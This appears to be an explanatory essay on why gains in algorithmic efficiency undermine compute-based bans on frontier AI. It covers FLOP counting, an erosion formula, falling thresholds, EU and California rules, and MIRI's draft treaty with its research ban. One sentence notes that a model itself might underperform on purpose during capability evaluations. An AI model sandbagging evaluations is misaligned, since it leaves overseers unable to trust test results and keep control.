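# Algorithmic efficiency gains as a problem for compute-based bans on frontier AI

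## Why better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit

A compute-based ban on frontier AI is a law or treaty that forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and "compute" means the computation used to train or run a model, or the hardware that supplies it. Since about 2010, developers have made models more capable largely by using more compute, which is why capping compute seems like a way to cap capability. But researchers also keep finding ways to get the same capability with less compute. Under a fixed limit that rules out every frontier model today, developers will be able to train models as capable as those some years from now, and stronger ones later.

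People who take this problem seriously disagree about how to respond. Some would keep lowering the limit, and others would restrict AI research as well as compute. Critics see it as a reason to abandon compute caps, while others would use a cap only to gain a few years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, wants a much longer ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's draft of a halt, an internationally enforced stop to developing more capable general AI that could last for decades. They argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, before someone builds superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). They also argue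 that humanity could not recover from failing to align a superintelligence.

### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During a training run, a computer passes text through the model as tokens, each a word or part of one. It compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Chip makers instead quote FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's figure the equivalent of the car's speed.

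For a standard language model the total follows from two numbers. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a widely used database of AI models, combines these into a rule of thumb:

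C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, and get about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models P includes only the active parameters.

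An inspector who knows nothing about the model can calculate the same total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second, and the Commission assumes in its examples that a real run achieves half of that. At that rate, a thousand H100s need about 23 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level above which MIRI would ban training.

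The Commission accepts compute estimates within 30 percent of the true figure. That margin is small compared with the changes in efficiency described below, which are severalfold each year. The exclusions from the count matter more. Under the EU rules, developers include the compute they spend generating private synthetic training data, but they may omit exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. They may also omit the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities they then transfer to a smaller one, a method called distillation. These exclusions are sensible in a law about the duties of companies that sell models, but in a ban they would leave uncounted much of the work that makes the limit obsolete.

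### Why regulators use compute

Compute matters to a regulator only as a stand-in for what a model can do. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), more training compute goes with lower loss, a measure of prediction error. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

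Supporters of a compute limit still defend it, mostly because compute can be estimated before training. A large run ties up thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so a developer has to plan it in advance and knows roughly how many FLOP it will use. Nobody can predict the finished model's abilities as reliably. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Evaluators can test for such abilities only during or after training, they struggle to prove that an ability is absent, and a company (or possibly the model itself) can underperform on purpose. Late information may be enough for a regulator who only wants reports, but a ban is meant to prevent certain models from being made, so a test of the finished model comes too late.

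Scher and colleagues think governments could verify a ban because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised AI chips. The company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

Lawmakers have so far used compute thresholds for milder purposes than a ban. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must test it and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler support using compute this way, as a first filter followed by closer examination, but a ban would rely on the threshold much more heavily.

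### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

With a given training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler count this among the strengths of compute thresholds because it makes them hard to evade. But training methods improve, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. This fall is called algorithmic progress, and it comes from better algorithms or better data. Examples include the field's move to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and more routine work such as filtering bad text out of the training set.

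A 2026 newsletter post from Epoch AI explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, or greater capability with the same compute.

Researchers combine both readings into one number, effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. Suppose last year's best method needed 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score on a test, and this year's needs 2.5 × 10^23, an efficiency gain of 4. A developer who spends the full 10^24 FLOP on the new method gets a model that would have taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP a year ago, so the run has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A legal limit of 10^24 actual FLOP would still allow this run.

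Heim and Koessler advise regulators against switching to a limit on effective compute for now. The size of the efficiency gain depends on which measure of performance is used, and experts have not agreed on one. Measuring the gain also requires examining the trained model, so regulators would lose the advantage of knowing the number before training. And checking a developer's figure may mean looking at its proprietary methods.

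Cheaper chips are often confused with better algorithms, but they have a different effect. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates the two with a pair of functions. An investment i buys a compute budget b = f_h(i) at current hardware prices, and algorithms turn that budget into performance p = f_a(b). When chips get cheaper, f_h improves and more people can afford 10^24 FLOP, but the models that 10^24 FLOP can produce are no better than before. Those models get better only when f_a improves, so only algorithmic progress weakens a limit written in FLOP.

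### The erosion formula

Suppose a capability needs C0 FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a factor g each year. After t years it needs

C(t) = C0 / g^t

A developer can reach the capability lawfully once C(t) has fallen to the legal limit L. Setting C0 / g^t equal to L and solving for t gives

t = log(C0 / L) / log(g)

Take a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, a limit of 10^24, and a tenfold fall each year. The capability starts out a hundred times over the limit. After one year it needs 10^25 FLOP, and after two years 10^24, at which point it passes under. (In the formula, log 100 / log 10 = 2.)

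Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the limit, lowering the limit adds less time than one might expect. Each tenfold cut would hold this capability back for one more year. The delay is far more sensitive to the rate g. The Epoch AI post gives a guess of around 10 for g, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Across that interval, the two-year delay in the example ranges from fourteen months to more than six and a half years.

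By the same arithmetic, how strict a limit of 10^24 FLOP is depends on the date. *Taking control* (2023), an earlier plan for a moratorium, recommended 10^24 FLOP as an initial threshold that regulators would have to update as new techniques appeared. Scher and colleagues chose the same figure two years later. If efficiency rose tenfold a year over that period, a developer at the limit in late 2025 had a hundred times the effective compute of one at the limit in late 2023.

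The formula treats g as constant, but a halt might itself slow the research that produces the gains. It also treats g as equal at every scale, but some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one set of experiments that the Epoch AI post describes, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If much of past progress came from such improvements, developers held below a low compute limit would gain less each year than the historical rate.

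Researchers can estimate C0 for a capability that some model already has, but not for the capabilities MIRI most fears. Scher and colleagues say they set their limit low because no one knows what scale of training would become dangerous. The formula can therefore give a rough date for when today's frontier models become lawful to build under a given cap, but it cannot give one for superintelligence.

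### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of a gain in efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that every actor can get higher performance from the same investment. These effects correspond to the horizontal and vertical readings of the Epoch AI graph, with money in place of FLOP.

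To show how the effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups: large investors at the frontier, companies with substantial but smaller budgets, and individuals or academics with very little money. The large investors reach new capabilities first. As efficiency improves, the others reach them too, but by then the large investors have used the same improvements to move further ahead. Pilz and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because a government that watches a handful of rich developers will see dangerous capabilities early, and those developers' stronger models may help defend against weaker ones in careless or malicious hands.

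A ban removes much of that reassurance. When nobody may train above L, the largest law-abiding developer cannot use its extra money to train a bigger model, so its only lead over others who can afford L FLOP is its private know-how. The performance effect still improves models at the limit each year, but those models come from developers the authorities can see, in runs they can inspect. The access effect applies to everyone else, and a ban on something that might be catastrophic fails if a single actor outside the rules succeeds.

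The worked example shows how quickly the number of possible violators could grow. On the assumptions used above, a hundred thousand H100s take about 23 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, a thousand H100s could reach the same capability in the same time after two years, and ten could do so after four. Ten H100s cost roughly $300,000 at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. For the reasons just given, it is doubtful that efficiency can improve this much at such small scales. Still, the trend makes enforcement harder, because inspectors can find a hall of a hundred thousand chips far more easily than a rack of ten.

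Restraint by leading developers does not solve this problem. In the conference version of their paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) consider a leading developer that correctly judges a model to be uncontrollable and does not deploy it. As efficiency rose, more actors would still gain the ability to build such a model, increasing the risk that one eventually does. For such dangers, they doubt that monitoring large computing clusters is enough and suggest that governments may need moratoria on specific areas of research.

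## The first answer: keep lowering the limit

If better algorithms weaken a fixed limit every year, the obvious remedy is to keep lowering it. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (*TIME*, March 2023), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Governments would lower it over the following years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms", with no exceptions for themselves or their militaries. The article gives no starting number or rate of decrease, but Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, so the ceiling might have to keep falling for that long.

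### The case for a falling limit

The erosion formula shows what a falling limit can achieve. Suppose the authorities divide the limit L by a factor r each year, while the compute that a capability needs falls by a factor g. The capability then becomes lawful after

t = log(C0 / L) / log(g / r)

If r equals g, the denominator is zero and the capability never becomes lawful. If r is smaller than g, the capability becomes lawful, but later than under a fixed limit. In the earlier example, the capability needs 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 10^24 and progress is tenfold each year, so a fixed limit delays the capability by two years. Lowering the limit threefold each year extends the delay to nearly four years, and lowering it fivefold extends it to more than six and a half. So a government can gain a lot of time without knowing the rate of progress exactly.

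A falling limit is still measured in FLOP, so it is as easy to check as a fixed one. Nobody has to police what researchers study or publish. The burden is also small at first, because most AI development uses far less than 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* gives cancer detection and trading algorithms as examples of work that does not depend on ever-larger training runs.

Heim and Koessler see a reason to lower a threshold more slowly than algorithms improve. Society may get better at defending itself, so a model of a given capability would do less harm in five years than it would today. That is plausible for risks such as cyberattacks, where defenders can use AI too. But it is a weak reason to relax a halt, because supporters of a halt fear a system that humanity would have only one chance to control.

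### The 2023 draft treaty

Later in 2023 Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote *Taking control*, turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti, 2023). It would require states to prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between that and a "Danger Threshold", which starts at 10^21 FLOP, would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute, but governments could enforce it only if they recognised such a system in time.

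The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. According to Article III, dangerous systems will need fewer computing resources over time because of algorithmic progress and discoveries such as new prompting techniques. The parties also promise to negotiate over an international agency that would take over adjusting both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely.

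The articles on review contain no formula for setting the new limit and no rule for deadlock. If the parties failed to agree, the old limit would stay in force and grow weaker as algorithms improved, so a state that wanted stronger AI could get it by stalling.

A limit set once a year also goes out of date between meetings. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, a limit that is right at one conference will be ten times too high just before the next. The conference could set each limit at the level it expects to need a year later, or it could meet more often. Heim and Koessler, writing about ordinary regulation, recommend a check at least every couple of months. At the same rate of progress, a limit would be only about 1.5 times too high after two months.

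Lowering the limit could also outlaw models that already exist. Article II forbids states to allow the development, possession or use of systems above the Moratorium Threshold. Read literally, this means that a cut from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would outlaw a model legally trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP the year before. Miotti may have intended this, but users could lose working products, which would give them good reason to lobby against a cut.

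### Choosing the next number

A fixed schedule deals with deadlock. If the treaty itself lowers the limit tenfold every January, states have to agree to stop the fall, so a state gains nothing by stalling. But negotiators must guess the rate of progress in advance, and estimates differ widely. Suppose they choose a tenfold schedule and progress turns out to be fiftyfold a year, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers likely. The capability in the example above then becomes lawful in just under three years. If progress is only twofold a year, the limit after three years is 125 times stricter than needed to hold capability constant. Supporters of a halt would much prefer a limit that is too strict, but the companies and scientists it restricts might not tolerate it for long.

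An agency could instead measure progress each year and lower the limit to match, much as governments adjust pensions to a price index. Heim and Koessler imagine that a standard measure of effective compute, perhaps based on an agreed basket of benchmarks, could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Adjusting the limit this way would avoid one of their objections to a limit on effective compute, because developers could look up the published FLOP limit before training.

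Their other objections still apply. Only a few papers had measured efficiency gains in AI when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, and the results depend on how much fine-tuning and prompting a model gets after its main training. The Washington think tank CNAS observed in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that some leading labs had begun withholding information about their most advanced models, so an index based on published methods would lag behind the best methods in use. Such an index would also give developers a new reason for secrecy, since anyone who reported an efficiency gain would lower the limit on their own training runs.

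Testing avoids the need for an index. An agency could train a model just under the limit with the best methods it knew, test it for dangerous abilities, and lower the limit if the results came too close to a danger line. The tests would pick up every source of progress at once, including better data. But the agency would learn of a problem only after someone could lawfully build the model, and new techniques can add abilities to a model that has passed its tests. For that reason, Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators might add a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude when they set a threshold. A halt would need a generous buffer because tests can miss an ability. Tests are probably most useful as a supplement to scheduled cuts, with a worrying result triggering an extra one.

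### Limits tied to the largest training run

Regulators can also set a threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning (2025) call this a "frontier-connected" threshold in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. In their version, a regulator might announce every three months that all new models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the current largest must meet extra reporting requirements.

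Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from 23 at the end of 2024, with more new models crossing it each year than the year before. By contrast, the rule that covers models within a factor of ten of the largest would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year throughout the period. The uncertainty is wide (6 to 35 models a year), but the forecast shows no strong upward trend.

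This is an advantage for a reporting rule. The government wants early sight of the most capable models at any given time, and a steady caseload lets a small office keep up. Companies far behind the frontier don't have to report. But the caseload stays steady only because the threshold rises with the compute used in the largest training runs, which has grown four- to fivefold a year. A halt needs a threshold that stays at the same level of capability, so the compute limit has to fall as algorithms become more efficient.

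The method also becomes circular under a ban, because the ban determines how large the largest lawful run can be. If the limit is a tenth of the largest run in history, nobody may lawfully break the record, so the limit never moves and better algorithms weaken it as they would any fixed limit. If the limit is instead a tenth of the largest run in the past year, and developers train right up to it, it falls tenfold each year whether or not algorithms improve.

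### How existing laws change their thresholds

The European Union and California use compute thresholds to select models for oversight, and legislators in both places expected to revise the numbers. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", which it can do through a delegated act, without new legislation. The article lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as possible reasons. Heim and Koessler suspect that the second reason reflects a misunderstanding, since only algorithmic progress weakens a threshold written in FLOP.

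Algorithmic improvements could justify moving the EU threshold in either direction. They make a 10^25 FLOP model more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also let more small companies and academics train capable models, so a lower threshold would burden many of them and strain the regulator's resources. Heim and Koessler interpret the Act as targeting whichever models are at the frontier at a given time, which would mean raising the threshold as training runs grow.

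So far the Commission has been slow to use its power. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. It later announced that its AI Office would start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

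California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53* (2025), requires the Department of Technology to review the definition of "frontier model" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), explains the review as a response to "scope creep", in which more and more models cross a fixed line. In the law's findings, the legislators also noted the opposite danger, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and wrote that this may call for additional legislation.

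These laws are a reasonable precedent for revising a compute threshold, but a poor one for lowering it every year. If the Commission hesitates to make a change that would presumably ease the burden on many companies, an international body would find it much harder to impose regular cuts that hurt them.

### When the limit reaches a single chip

Even if a body chose the right limit and had the power to impose it, the limit would eventually fall to a level that ordinary hardware could reach. Inspectors can enforce a training limit only if they know where the chips are, so a ban also needs a rule about how many chips people may keep without monitoring. MIRI's draft agreement sets this threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, meaning AI chips with the combined computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

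If algorithms improve tenfold, sixteen chips can do what 160 could do a year earlier. To keep unmonitored training runs as weak as they were at the start, the authorities have to shrink the permitted cluster at the same rate:

N(t) = 16 / g^t

The cluster is down to one chip when g^t = 16, or t = log 16 / log g. That takes about 2.5 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about 1.2 years if it improves tenfold.

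| Time since the start | Permitted H100-equivalents at 3× a year | Permitted H100-equivalents at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 16 |
| 6 months | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 1 year | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 3 years | 0.6 | 0.016 |
| 4 years | 0.2 | 0.0016 |

The problem arrives sooner if the initial limit is stricter. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person. Their page *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* puts the price of nine at $270,000 or more, so few private individuals would notice the rule at first. But a limit of eight would fall to one chip after 1.9 years if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, and after eleven months if it improves tenfold a year.

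Until then, the rule affects mainly companies, universities and a few rich hobbyists. Once the limit falls below one chip, the authorities can no longer just count the chips in a cluster. They have to license individual devices, including weaker ones as the limit keeps falling. The limit reaches a tenth of an H100, which the best gaming graphics cards already exceed, after about 4.6 years if efficiency improves threefold a year and 2.2 years if it improves tenfold. Inspectors would then need to track machines bought for gaming, video editing or engineering simulations, and most of the owners would have no interest in training AI.

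Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated this prospect while discussing a plan to restrict AI chips. One feared that ordinary families could never again buy a useful home computer. Another replied that the plan included such restrictions only if consumer demand for compute grew rapidly, and that economic data would reveal this growth. That reply overlooks algorithmic progress. If the limit keeps falling to offset this progress, it will reach home computers even if they never get faster.

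The limit on training runs has a similar problem, because every cut brings in more developers. Kumar and Manning's data show 19 notable models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2023, and 54 above 10^23. The database leaves out many smaller models, so the true increase is larger. A limit that keeps falling will also eventually cover specialised scientific tools, unless the law exempts them. Heim and Koessler report that biological tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, so they fall below the limit at first. In the *TIME* article, Yudkowsky considered an exemption for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, but would have dropped it at once if it complicated the ban.

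The dates in the table assume that small clusters benefit from new algorithms as much as large ones do. If they benefit less, the permitted cluster could shrink more slowly. But if the halt has to last for decades, regulators would probably still run out of chips to take away. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect AI to need enormous amounts of computing power forever, and they now want a ban on research as well as a limit on chips.

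## MIRI's answer: limit compute and restrict research

A compute limit that keeps falling will eventually reach home computers unless algorithms stop improving. MIRI therefore wants to stop the research that improves algorithms. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward".

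### What the book's authors ask for

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person, but they don't claim that danger begins at that point. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they reason that a limit set too high could kill everyone, whereas one set too low would hamper a few people's projects, so they see no sense in trying to find out exactly how large a data centre can safely be.

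*Why a research ban?*, another page of the supplement, proposes making it illegal to publish "clever new AI algorithms". Its main example is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which it credits with starting the boom in language models. The page leaves open how many more breakthroughs it will take before AI systems can do AI research and build smarter successors, saying it could be one or five.

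They admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some people might share results through underground networks. But they guess that a ban on publishing would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations, and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. They give no data for that figure. Their argument could hold even if the figure were much lower, because a ban would also remove most of the salaries, university grants and billions in corporate spending that now pay for the research. Algorithmic progress would then be much slower, though it probably wouldn't stop.

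Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that even if nobody trained another language model or built another large data centre, people could study the inner workings of existing models, learn something about how intelligence works, and use it to design more efficient algorithms. This argument is awkward for supporters of a halt, because alignment researchers also study the inner workings of models, and a halt is supposed to give them time to do it.

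### Limits on training

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts these demands into treaty language. A version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, uses the same numbers but rather different institutions. The main limits are as follows.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
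| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips in one cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

Scher and colleagues call 10^24 FLOP the Strict Threshold. It is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. A run of that size would cost around a million dollars, according to a MIRI post explaining the choice of thresholds.

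The draft's rules for counting FLOP prevent developers from getting a larger allowance by switching to a different number format. A chip can perform more operations per second if it stores each number in fewer bits, at the cost of some precision. Developers must therefore report either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16 bits, whichever is higher.

Runs above the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP need permission. Before training starts, the developer's government reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert agency, with the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if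 the model shows worrying abilities. The body can also make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considers safe, and some of those runs may exceed the Strict Threshold.

The 10^23 FLOP cap limits further training of models that exist when the agreement begins. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text first, then use post-training to make it better at particular things, such as following instructions. The draft treats all further training of an older model as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of which anyone can download. Scher and colleagues think governments couldn't stop people from using these models but could stop large modifications to them.

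The post-training cap may be the weakest of the training limits. A developer who starts with a downloaded model benefits from all the compute used to train it, perhaps hundreds of times what the cap allows. A better post-training method would therefore improve a model already far above the Strict Threshold. Scher and colleagues name innovations that make better use of fine-tuning as a major risk to the agreement.

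The counting rules also leave some room for evasion. Article IV limits each run separately and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer could try to split a large job into many small ones. The definition of a training run covers only computation that adjusts a model's parameters, not the compute used to generate training data, so a developer might use a powerful older model to write the training material for a new one. Inspectors would see that data, and could object to it, only in runs above 10^22 FLOP. Negotiators could fix both problems in the technical annexes, which Scher and colleagues leave mostly unwritten.

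### A list of approved techniques

A developer who needs approval for a run may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the Coalition Technical Body maintains. MIRI expects the list to contain methods that existed before the agreement. If inspectors found a newer method in a developer's code, they would treat it as evidence that someone had broken the research ban.

The whitelist addresses the erosion problem by keeping algorithms largely fixed in the runs that inspectors can see. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP in the tenth year of the agreement would use much the same methods as one trained in the first year. New methods would help only people who train in secret or stay below 10^22 FLOP.

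The erosion formula gives a rough estimate of how much time this could add. Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP when the agreement starts, and illicit research still makes training three times more efficient each year. People would reach the capability after 4.2 years if they could use the new methods in runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, and after 8.4 years if the limit were 10^22 FLOP. If efficiency instead improved tenfold each year, the lower limit would extend the delay from two years to four.

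These dates are optimistic, because the whitelist constrains only developers who declare their runs. Someone who owns a small cluster can ignore the Monitored Threshold, and how far they could get depends on the limit on chips.

### Sixteen unmonitored chips

Under Article V, governments have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Private companies can keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely. Governments must update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

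The draft defines a cluster broadly so that owners can't escape the rule by spreading chips around. Chips count together if they are in the same place, are linked by fast connections, or work on the same job. The threshold for a fast connection is 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres.

The 16-chip limit is twice the one in the book, and Scher and colleagues chose it to fit the training thresholds. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, would take about a week to reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. At 16 bits it would take twice as long.

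Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities more than private individuals. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

The chip limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. MIRI concedes in its post on thresholds that a limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The draft relies partly on whistleblowers and on governments making "reasonable efforts" to watch chip sales. It does not require owners to register individual chips.

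On MIRI's assumptions, sixteen H100s could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, which is fifty times the Monitored Threshold, and their owner would never have had to declare them. In the example with threefold progress, someone prepared to train illegally for a year could start a successful run after about 4.8 years, compared with 8.4 years for someone who stays below 10^22 FLOP. So a patient violator with a legal number of chips could remove most of the delay that the whitelist adds. Like the dates given earlier for shrinking clusters, this estimate may overstate what small clusters can do.

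### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capability or dramatically reduce the compute required
- methods for training across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the FLOP thresholds
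- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Better chips don't weaken a limit written in FLOP, but they make cheating easier. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, so it is easier to hide.

A Research Controls division within the technical body would sort the restricted work into two classes. Scientists could continue Controlled Research if they let the division monitor and review it. Governments would have to prevent Banned Research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply tools or chips for it. The list is broad so that people cannot split a project between countries to avoid the ban. If a company in one country hired an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would be responsible.

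Under the restrictions, professors could not teach banned training methods and journals could not publish them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Authorities would look for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

The draft does not settle which research is controlled and which is banned, so it leaves the most important decision to the Research Controls division. Its wording on training methods is also too narrow by MIRI's own reasoning. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, but the article mentions only research that would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. A technique that reduces compute by 10 percent is not dramatic, but eleven such techniques in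 a year would together reduce it about threefold.

The draft on the book's website avoids this problem by restricting any improvement, however small, to the methods behind frontier models that would raise their capability or efficiency. It also restricts all research into computer AI paradigms other than machine learning. This wording would affect many more scientists, and Scher and colleagues seem to have narrowed it to limit the damage to ordinary research. Under their version, the Research Controls division could still interpret "materially advance" broadly, and the whitelist would keep small improvements out of declared runs even if the research was legal.

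The exemption for specific applications is another difficulty. Research on subjects such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling stays legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities, but a method developed for one field can spread to others. The 2017 transformer paper was mostly about machine translation, and a reviewer at the time could reasonably have classed it as research on a specific application.

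### Why MIRI thinks a compute limit is not enough

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea", but defend them on the grounds that a limit on compute alone would leave developers free to advance AI through better algorithms.

Scher and colleagues first consider steady algorithmic progress. Citing Ho and colleagues (2024), they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If the limit on unmonitored chips had to fall at the same rate, monitoring would eventually extend to consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try. The research ban is meant partly to spare the public this much more intrusive form of control.

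A sudden jump in algorithmic efficiency, unlike steady progress, gives regulators no time to react. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. After a jump of that size, regulators would have to cut the permitted cluster from sixteen chips to about two to keep unmonitored training as weak as before. The transformer experiments show that the size of such a jump depends on the scale of training, so 7.2 is a rough guide. The possibility of a large, unforeseen gain, whatever its exact size, is the best reason to prefer a research ban to a scheduled reduction in the limit.

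Finally, Scher and colleagues worry that someone will find an entirely different way to build AI. Current models learn from far more data than a human does, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible. They mention brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and older rule-based approaches as fields the agreement might one day have to restrict. They think a new paradigm would probably need far less compute than deep learning, so the chip limits would be of little use. They don't estimate how likely such a discovery is. A narrower agreement that banned only machine learning could make it more likely, because researchers would have a reason to look for methods outside the legal definition.

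### How the limits can change

Research restrictions are unlikely to stop all algorithmic progress, so someone has to be able to adjust the compute thresholds. Article III gives that power mainly to the United States and China, the first two members of the Executive Council. The technical body proposes changes, and either country can veto them.

If waiting for the usual procedure would create a security risk, the Director-General of the technical body can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. To last longer than thirty days, the change needs the approval of the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

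If someone discovered a training method seven times as efficient as the old ones, the Director-General could cut every limit sevenfold the same week. But if one of the two countries refused to confirm the cut, the old limits would return after thirty days. The whitelist would still keep the method out of declared runs, so the deadlock would do the most harm in small clusters, where no inspector checks which techniques people use.

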